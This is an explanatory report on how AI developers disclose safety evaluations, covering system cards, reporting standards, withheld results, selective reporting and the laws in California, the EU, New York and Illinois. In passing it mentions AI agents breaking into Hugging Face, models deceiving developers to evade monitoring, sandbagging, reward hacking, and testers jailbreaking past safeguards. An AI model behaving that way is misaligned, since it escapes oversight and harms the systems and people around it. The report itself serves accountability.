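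These results probably overstate how well the industry reports its evaluations, because the researchers chose three of the most detailed reports available. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so a low score does not mean that they broke a rule they had agreed to follow. The standard's main weakness is that its first version leaves out uplift studies and red teaming, which are often the best evidence on whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

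### The latest reports from the three leading companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report tests of dangerous capabilities, but they emphasize different things. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the companies' cards from late 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, covering red teaming by several outside organizations and tests of deception and sycophancy. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on agents, reward hacking and the model's inner workings, and also assessed the model's welfare. Google's card for Gemini 3 also covered safety, but gave more space to training data, architecture and environmental impact.

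Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, shows how much test settings matter. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in the finished product. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it refused malicious requests least often. A reader who missed the note about safeguards would mistake these results for the product's behaviour. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of the model in a test of covert influence campaigns.

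The card's summary is also fairly open about uncertainty and bad news. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on election integrity, though within the margin of error, and that it handled long conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), led its safety section with the model's best-ever scores on the automated behavioural audit. Both accounts can be accurate, but a customer who plans to use the model with sensitive personal data would learn more from the card.

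All three companies use outside testers. Anthropic named METR and a firm called Frontier Design as testers of Opus 5.5, and added AISI for Mythos 5.2. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic wrote that external testing of the model's AI research ability was consistent with the company's own conclusion. Readers can't judge how much support this adds without knowing what the testers tried, how long they had and which version they used.

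Anthropic often justifies a release by comparing the new model with an earlier one. It argued that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already publicly available and which Anthropic had rated as having very low alignment risk. The argument for Opus 4.8 was weaker because the public could not use the model it was compared with. Anthropic's comparison for Opus 5.5 was more specific. It said the model was below its second biology threshold because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold.

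In passages of the Mythos 5.2 card that thezvi quotes, Anthropic wrote that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. An expert can check this description against the model's answers more easily than a bare statement that the model is not yet dangerous.

### Three proposals for better reports

STREAM calls for details of a particular kind of test. Three separate proposals (Audit Cards, EvalCards and Evaluation Cards) address other gaps.

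*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reports state who did the testing, what access and time they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. It also recommends that reports justify the choice of methods and state the assumptions and limitations. Suppose two teams each report that they found no dangerous behaviour, but one had a week with the public version of the model and the other had three months with a version that never refused requests. Without these details, a reader might give both findings the same weight.

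One study scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025, from both developers and outside organisations, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). Reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Twelve reports included some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Four Google DeepMind documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so reporting quality can vary a lot within one company.

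EvalCards are one-page summaries that list the languages and input types a developer tested and give each result with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. They also have space for outside risk assessments, and Dhar and colleagues want each card to come with a procedure for challenging its claims. The fixed form makes gaps obvious. When the researchers filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, it listed 63 languages and 11 capability scores, but every safety field read "N.A". The card for OLMo 2, another small model, gave one safety score, 80.6, without a metric, so a reader could not tell what the number meant.

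*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online database rather than a form for developers to fill in. The database contains about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For each result, it shows whether settings are missing, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. It also shows which part of a test a score covers. For example, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is for the advanced questions in a 500-problem version of that test.

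In the database, 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one setting that a researcher would need to rerun the test. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9 per cent. For tests of agents, the plan and limits of the evaluation were always missing. Only 1.8 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the database's 5 per cent threshold.

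These figures describe results as they appear in public databases and on leaderboards, so they may overstate how much developers leave out. A setting that a company mentions on page 140 of a PDF might never be entered in the database. The 5 per cent threshold also does not account for sampling error, so some of the disagreements could be due to chance. The gaps in the database are still a real problem, because a setting that is hard to find is not much use to someone comparing 20 models.

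### Whether transparency scores measure safety

Mamirov and colleagues used a checklist of topics to rank companies on their documentation for 50 models. Their software searched the web for each model's documentation, and three AI graders decided by majority vote whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. The process cost less than $3. Anthropic, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI each scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60 per cent.

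Safety topics accounted for many of the lost points. Each of the 50 models could earn up to 4 points for documentation of deception tests, and together they lost 148 of the possible 200. They also lost 124 of 200 points for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is meant to assess what companies do as well as what they document. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used public documents, outside test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

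| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D | C− |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | F |

xAI thus scored as well as Anthropic in one ranking and failed in the other. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since the rankings are about six months apart and xAI's overall grade fell from D to F in that time. But the two methods also reward different things. The institute criticised xAI for publishing no evaluation of AI research ability. The Atlas has no item for that danger, so a company that never tests for it loses no points.

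The Atlas also gives 51 of its 100 points to matters such as architecture, training data and intended users. A developer that documented these fully could score 51 per cent without running any safety tests, and would need only 29 of the remaining 49 points to reach 80. The safety points depend on how thorough the report is rather than how safe the model is. A company would get all 4 points for deception by publishing detailed evidence that its model often deceives users, and fewer for a vague report on an honest model.

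Disclosure may still be relevant to safety. Across the nine companies in the institute's index, grades for information sharing and current harms have a correlation of about 0.8 when converted from letters to numbers. The current harms category is closer to actual conduct, since it covers benchmark results, incidents, privacy and military use. But most of the correlation comes from the gap between the three leading companies and the rest, and among the other six it is only about 0.3. Z.ai and Alibaba, for example, share less than Meta but have better grades for current harms.

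Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and a reviewer who admires a company's openness may also grade its conduct more generously. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A disclosure score is therefore best read as a measure of how much outsiders can check. Customers who want to know which model is less likely to harm them need the test results.

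### Corrections after release

Anthropic lists corrections at the front of its system cards. The Opus 4.5 card originally misstated the model's training on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It also mistakenly charted scores from the public test set, which the model had trained on. According to the changelog, Anthropic replaced these with scores from the semi-private set on 24 November 2025, the day of the release.

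The size of a correction is a poor guide to its importance. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed a score on a test of image understanding from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent, which hardly matters. In the Opus 4.8 card, it changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A researcher who repeated the test using the original description might have got a lower score and suspected Anthropic of exaggerating.

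Anthropic also changed the Opus 4.6 card's description of a commitment from covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to covering only "all future frontier models" more capable than it. Anthropic explained that the new wording matches the commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. The correction is legitimate, but the added word could exclude a model that Anthropic does not consider to be at the frontier. Readers can notice this only because the changelog quotes both versions.

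Cards can also misreport evidence about other models or from outside the company. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had actually come from Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. The simplest protection against misreporting outside findings is for evaluators to publish their own reports, so that readers can compare them with the card.

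Some updates reflect a change in the product. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the card's description of its safeguards on the development of advanced language models, because the original text described their initial version. An evaluation run under the old safeguards may not apply to the new ones, so the company should also list in the changelog which tests it repeated.

In May 2025, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that showed several models' results side by side for harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicts between instructions from different sources. OpenAI said it would update the page periodically, whereas a system card describes a model at launch. It also said the page gave only a snapshot of its safety work. Such a page is a reliable record only if each score has a date and a model version, and old scores remain available. Otherwise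 a company could replace a bad result or switch to an easier test without readers noticing.

### Length and usability

At two minutes a page, a 319-page card takes more than ten hours to read. Even thezvi, who reviews these cards regularly, wrote that he had to skip parts of a card that long. Readers with the most influence over policy may have even less time. In interviews for *Evaluation Cards*, all the policy specialists said that people in their field need clear takeaways because they have limited time to piece together the technical details.

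Much of the evidence in this account, including the results of tests with safeguards switched off, comes from long cards. A 20-page card might have left it out, so shorter reports wouldn't necessarily be better. But long reports can also omit important details. A developer could satisfy several of the neglected STREAM items in a paragraph or two by giving one sample question and the score that would have changed its conclusion.

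Inconsistent organisation makes long reports harder to use. When Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and those of five leading models, they found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. They suggest that developers also publish the main facts in a standard format that software can read. A researcher could then compare the settings of 20 models in a spreadsheet instead of searching through thousands of pages.

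*Evaluation Cards* presents the same record differently for different readers. Its research view lists the missing settings by name, while a policymaker can read in its summary view that "how this model was prompted during testing is not documented". Developers could organise system cards similarly. The first few pages could give each release decision, the tests behind it and the result that would have changed the decision. The settings, sample questions and full scores could go in an appendix and a data file.

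## Late, missing and withheld results

When a developer releases a model without safety results, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the tests or withheld the results. The developer itself may know how dangerous the model is, but only if it ran the tests. In other cases, developers publish the results weeks after the model, or on time but with parts removed.

Developers sometimes have a legal reason to skip a test. In the United States it is illegal to generate sexual images of children, even to test whether a model can produce them. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that some developers of image generators therefore test harmless stand-ins instead, and that others avoid such testing entirely. Both groups could still tell the public whether and how they tested.

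### What developers promised

At a meeting convened by the White House in July 2023, several leading AI companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", as quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. According to Fortune, the promise covered major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It set no deadline, and some people argue that a company can keep it by publishing a report well after releasing the model.

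In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It included Elon Musk's xAI, which had not publicly joined the White House promise. The signatories agreed to disclose what their models can do and which uses are inappropriate, and to be open about their risk assessments. They made exceptions for information that would increase risk, and for commercial secrets if disclosure would do harm out of proportion to its benefit to society. They also said they should give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the information they could not publish.

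Both promises were voluntary and let the companies decide whether a model was significant, when its report was due and what was too sensitive to include.

### Three releases in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety results until weeks later, in April. It called the first version experimental and said that a model card would come when the model was generally available. Until the card appeared, as the publication Transformer points out, nobody outside Google could be sure whether it had tested the model or whether the model had dangerous abilities. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, because the public could already use the model and faced the same risks whatever Google called it.

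OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it did not need one because it was not a frontier model. The omission is defensible under the White House promise, which covered only models beyond the state of the art. But readers had to trust OpenAI's claim that the model added no new danger. A one-page comparison with a model OpenAI had already tested would have let them check it.

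xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and its representatives did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He said it had run tests of dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". Marks worked for a competitor, but he asked the right questions: which tests xAI had run, whether it had done them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. xAI published a model card in August.

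The Grok 4 case is the clearest breach of the three. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, was presenting the model as one of the world's most advanced, and gave no reason for withholding the results. But a report on dangerous capabilities might not have prevented the model's most visible problem. Fortune reported that users found Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before responding on political subjects. Tests of hacking or biology would not have revealed this behavior.

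A late report can't help a customer who chose a model in its first week. It also gives outside experts no chance to spot a bad test before people rely on the result. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public should hear about new abilities closer to when companies notice them, which can be well before release. The delay matters most for models with public weights, which developers can't withdraw.

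### The count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The researchers could match a published safety result to 31 of the releases, or 3.6 per cent. Nine of these had a result by launch, and the other 22 got one later. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and Reuters does not explain the remaining 13.

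SemiAnalysis counted results on harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities as disclosures if they concerned a named model. It did not count general claims that a developer had tested a model or trained it to be safe. DeepSeek, for example, states in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) notes that such a statement differs from a result that readers can link to a particular release.

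According to Arab 48, the total includes 741 product models and 116 research models, and the researchers did not count a flagship model's result for its other sizes and versions. This is reasonable, since a smaller version may refuse harmful requests less reliably than the flagship, but it greatly affects the percentages. A developer that publishes a thorough report on its flagship and none on nine smaller versions has a rate of 10 per cent, while a developer with one model and one thin report has a rate of 100 per cent. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies by these rates, and added that finding no result does not prove that a company ran no test.

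SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding is more worrying, and it does not depend on how anyone counts versions.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count doesn't measure how far behind them the Chinese companies are. GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions would count as three releases without a result at launch by the same method. The Future of Life Institute also graded xAI no higher than Alibaba for information sharing.

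Safety reporting on image and video generators has similar gaps in several countries. Kale and colleagues looked for the model cards of 14 widely used generators and found none for five, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine. Of the nine generators with cards, only OpenAI's two Sora models had results on child sexual abuse material. The researchers caution that a generator without such documentation may still have safeguards.

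Outside testers can sometimes supply results that a developer left out. Z.ai reported no results on whether attackers could hijack agents running on its GLM-5.2 model, so CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, measured this itself. It chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of task and attack route, such as an email or a calendar event. But such tests usually come after release, and they can't show what the developer knew beforehand.

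### How selective reporting misleads

A developer can publish an unredacted report on launch day and still mislead readers by choosing which tests to include. Suppose it compares a new model with the old one on 20 independent tests, and the two models are equally safe. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, each test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

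Half of these false differences would favour the new model. The chance of at least one significant improvement is therefore 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent.

| Independent tests, with no real change | Chance of at least one significant difference | Chance of at least one significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

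Overlapping tests, such as two sets of jailbreak prompts, produce fewer independent chances of a false result. If 20 tests carry only as much information as five, the row for five applies.

Selective reporting is even easier if a developer doesn't mention statistical significance. With no real change, about ten of the 20 scores would rise slightly by chance. The developer could report those ten accurately, leave out the rest, and show only improvements.

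Readers who know there were 20 tests can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each one. Dividing the 5 per cent level by 20 gives 0.25 per cent, which brings the chance of at least one false result back to about 5 per cent. A difference would then need a *z* of about 3 instead of 1.96. The stricter level also misses more real changes, so it is better for checking advertised improvements than for detecting warning signs. A developer should still investigate a decline in safety that is significant only at the 5 per cent level.

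Safety reporting doesn't work if readers see five results and don't know about the other 15. Reuel and colleagues complain that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which leaves gaps that are very hard to define. Their database can show that a developer published a score without stating a test setting, but it has no entry for a test whose result was never published.

One remedy is to register tests in advance, as medical researchers do with drug trials. Before running a test, the developer would deposit with an outside body a dated plan that names the model version, the items, the grader, the metric and the result that would change the decision. To keep the plan secret until release, the developer could publish only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Anyone who later received the plan could recalculate the hash to confirm that the text had not changed.

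Registration has to allow for unplanned work. Red teamers can't list in advance the failures they will discover, and a developer sometimes has to repair a test partway through, as Anthropic did when the CORE-Bench grader was rejecting correct answers. The developer can report such work if it labels the work as unplanned and shows the result before and after any repair. Reuel and colleagues include registration in their reporting framework but leave the plans themselves to separate registration systems, because forms that ask evaluators for unpublished information tend to go unused.

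A developer could also try out a test in private and register it only after seeing a good result. A list of every test run on the model would make this harder. Each entry could give the test's purpose, date and model version, and say whether the result was published, withheld or abandoned, with a reason. For example, a reader who learns that a company ran 20 tests, published 12, withheld five and abandoned three as faulty can ask about the other eight. The company would still write the list itself, so protecting employees who report false or missing entries would make the list more credible.

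### Testing the reasons for secrecy

The usual reasons for withholding results are that publishing them would help criminals, spoil the test, reveal trade secrets, invade someone's privacy or weaken security. Each reason can justify removing some details, but companies and governments sometimes use these reasons to withhold much more.

In 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American institute published its biology findings. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, the model did about as well as comparable models and, in most cases, significantly worse than human experts. With access to biological software, it improved and at times beat the experts. The British institute did not publish its biology findings "at this time", according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s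 Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The page gives no reason, and the American institute left the wording unchanged when it updated the page in March 2025.

The British tests may have covered more dangerous subjects, which could justify the secrecy. But the American findings show that a tester can publish general conclusions about biology without giving instructions for causing harm. Because the British institute gave no reason, readers can't tell whether it found something alarming, found nothing or doubted its own test.

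If a tester publishes reassuring results and withholds alarming ones, readers will soon learn that a missing result means an alarming one. To avoid this, the tester has to decide what to withhold before seeing the results, and apply the same rule whether they are reassuring or alarming.

The risk of spoiling a test can justify withholding the questions, but very rarely the score. In the same exercise, the British institute used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which were private. It kept the private ones unpublished so that they would not end up in training data, but still reported that the model solved 36 per cent of the tasks at "apprentice" level, compared with 29 per cent for the best of the other models.

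Security findings can also be published without describing the attacks in full. US AISI and UK AISI both reported that they could get around the model's safeguards, and UK AISI did so partly with jailbreaks that it had developed privately and did not describe. Publishing these results showed customers that they shouldn't rely on the model's refusals alone, and gave attackers little that they couldn't have found by trying.

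Privacy is a good reason to withhold transcripts. OpenAI tests models on real conversations, and a user's messages about self-harm could identify them even after OpenAI has removed their name. Developers can still report how often the model failed in such conversations, because that figure doesn't identify anyone.

Trade secrets are harder to judge, because outsiders don't know what a rival would gain. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company redacts some sensitive details from its published risk reports, such as those about its training methods and the organisations it works with. Few people would object to hiding a training method. But in August Anthropic said publicly only that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, and it is hard to see what secret this protected, since the company published a precise estimate in November.

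Kale and colleagues point out that a model card describing protections against child sexual abuse material helps responsible users choose a well-protected model, but also helps offenders find unprotected ones. Secrecy would not fully solve this, because offenders share what works. And if only the developers of well-protected models publish, offenders can infer that the other models are weaker.

The researchers observe that disclosing protections only works if developers can't release a model without them, which they can currently do. If every model had to meet a minimum standard before release, a developer could announce that its model had passed without directing offenders to one that had not. It could share the details of how the protections work only with child-protection organisations and other trusted reviewers.

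### Disclosure in tiers

In tiered disclosure, a developer gives different readers different amounts of detail about the same evidence. The table shows one way to divide it.

| Reader | What they could see |
|---|---|
| The public | The list of tests, the scores with their margins of error, the conclusion, and a mark and a reason wherever something is missing |
| Researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Sample questions, full settings and selected transcripts |
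| An outside reviewer | The complete report, internal evidence and answers from staff |
| Government specialists | Findings that would help someone build a weapon or break into a system |

Anthropic has introduced parts of such a system. The table of contents in its first risk report, from February 2026, includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it concerned. When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it had a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to tell readers where evidence they can't see influenced its conclusions, which helps them judge how much they are taking on trust.

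By August 2026 Anthropic's policy required it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to a news item on the brokerage site Webull. This rule is useful but doesn't cover facts that were never in the draft. thezvi welcomed the August report as more revealing than it had to be, on the presumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic tried to check for omissions by giving a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asking whether the draft left out or over-redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement of the model's conflict of interest. The exercise takes little effort and might catch an honest mistake, but it can't replace an outside reviewer, because Anthropic trained the model and chose what it could see.

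The policy requires outside review only in some cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that an independent third party must review a report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic therefore decides whether its own redactions are significant enough to require a review. It defines "highly capable" by its research-speed threshold, which it said in November it had met, so the requirement may soon apply. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also had the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

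Only a reviewer with the full report can check whether the public version leads to the same conclusion. METR's objection to the vague speed-up figure in the August report came from such a comparison.

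## What developers must tell regulators

Under the voluntary promises, each developer decided what to report and when. Laws in California and the European Union (EU) now govern some of these decisions, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Under these laws, officials also receive some information that the public never sees.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company whose models all fall below that threshold would have no duties under the law, even if one of them were dangerous. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

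The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers therefore don't have to report tests of self-harm conversations, bias or sycophancy.

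By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put these in a system card. Calling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would probably not delay this duty, because the law counts almost any release to outside users as deployment.

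SB 53 doesn't require developers to include a margin of error in their summaries, describe how they elicited the model's capabilities, or say what result would have changed their conclusion. A report could comply with the law and still omit most of what STREAM recommends.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

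Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
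- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

This definition is narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The break-in would probably meet it only if the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth item describes, and lawyers could disagree about whether they did.

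SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check whether a redaction was necessary.

The law also bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, which face up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

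Earlier drafts were stricter. Legislators added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. They also removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential.

### The European model report

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

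The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into detailed steps. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, they must explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable, how much safety margin they allowed and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the explanation. They also describe the model, its expected uses, its safeguards and how they decided to proceed.

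The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each test, the developer describes the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with human performance, and supplies at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three public reports they studied included a sample question or specified a result that would overturn its conclusion, so the AI Office should receive evidence that readers of those reports lacked.

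The Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which means external validity, internal validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that flaws in the method do not explain the result, and reproducibility means that others could repeat the test and get a consistent result. Developers must also draw out at least as much of the model's ability as likely misusers could, and reduce the chance that the model deceives the testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

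The developer gives the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the EU market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The developer can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

The public gets much less information than regulators do. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

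The EU code's deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter than California's. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The cybersecurity category fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than anything in SB 53 does.

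### How the Commission has used its powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm article on Mondaq, dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

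In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the summer's incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act applies to models on the market. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Courts are not bound by this reading, and developers have a strong reason to contest it, because under it a failed test could lead to a fine.

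On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said investigations could follow.

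### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version follows SB 53 closely, with the same definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk, and the same ban on misleading statements.

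The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs from SB 53 in several ways that affect what officials learn:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to any departure from three-monthly summaries of internal risk. In California the developer can set its own schedule.
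- Large developers must file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and renew it every two years.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The office can also write rules and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. It could therefore ask for margins of error without a new statute.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's law. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts a year later. Developers must make the summaries in their release reports machine-readable so that others can check their claims more easily.

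From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The audit could catch a company that ignored its own threshold, but a company with a vague threshold might pass easily.

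### Federal law and China

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress can override a state statute with a federal law, and courts can strike it down. When Davis Wright Tremaine compared the three states' laws in July 2026, no federal statute had replaced them.

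California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can also let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of state ones, if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits.

China's main rules apply to services offered to the public rather than to models above a certain size. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard sets pass marks for the assessment. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer.

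The Chinese rules are stricter than the American ones in one respect, because they set minimum scores for a service and count over-refusal as a failure. But they focus on content users see, such as political material and discrimination. A Chinese developer can comply without testing whether its model helps a novice make a biological weapon, which may partly explain why SemiAnalysis found so few published tests of that kind.

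### One uncertain result under each law

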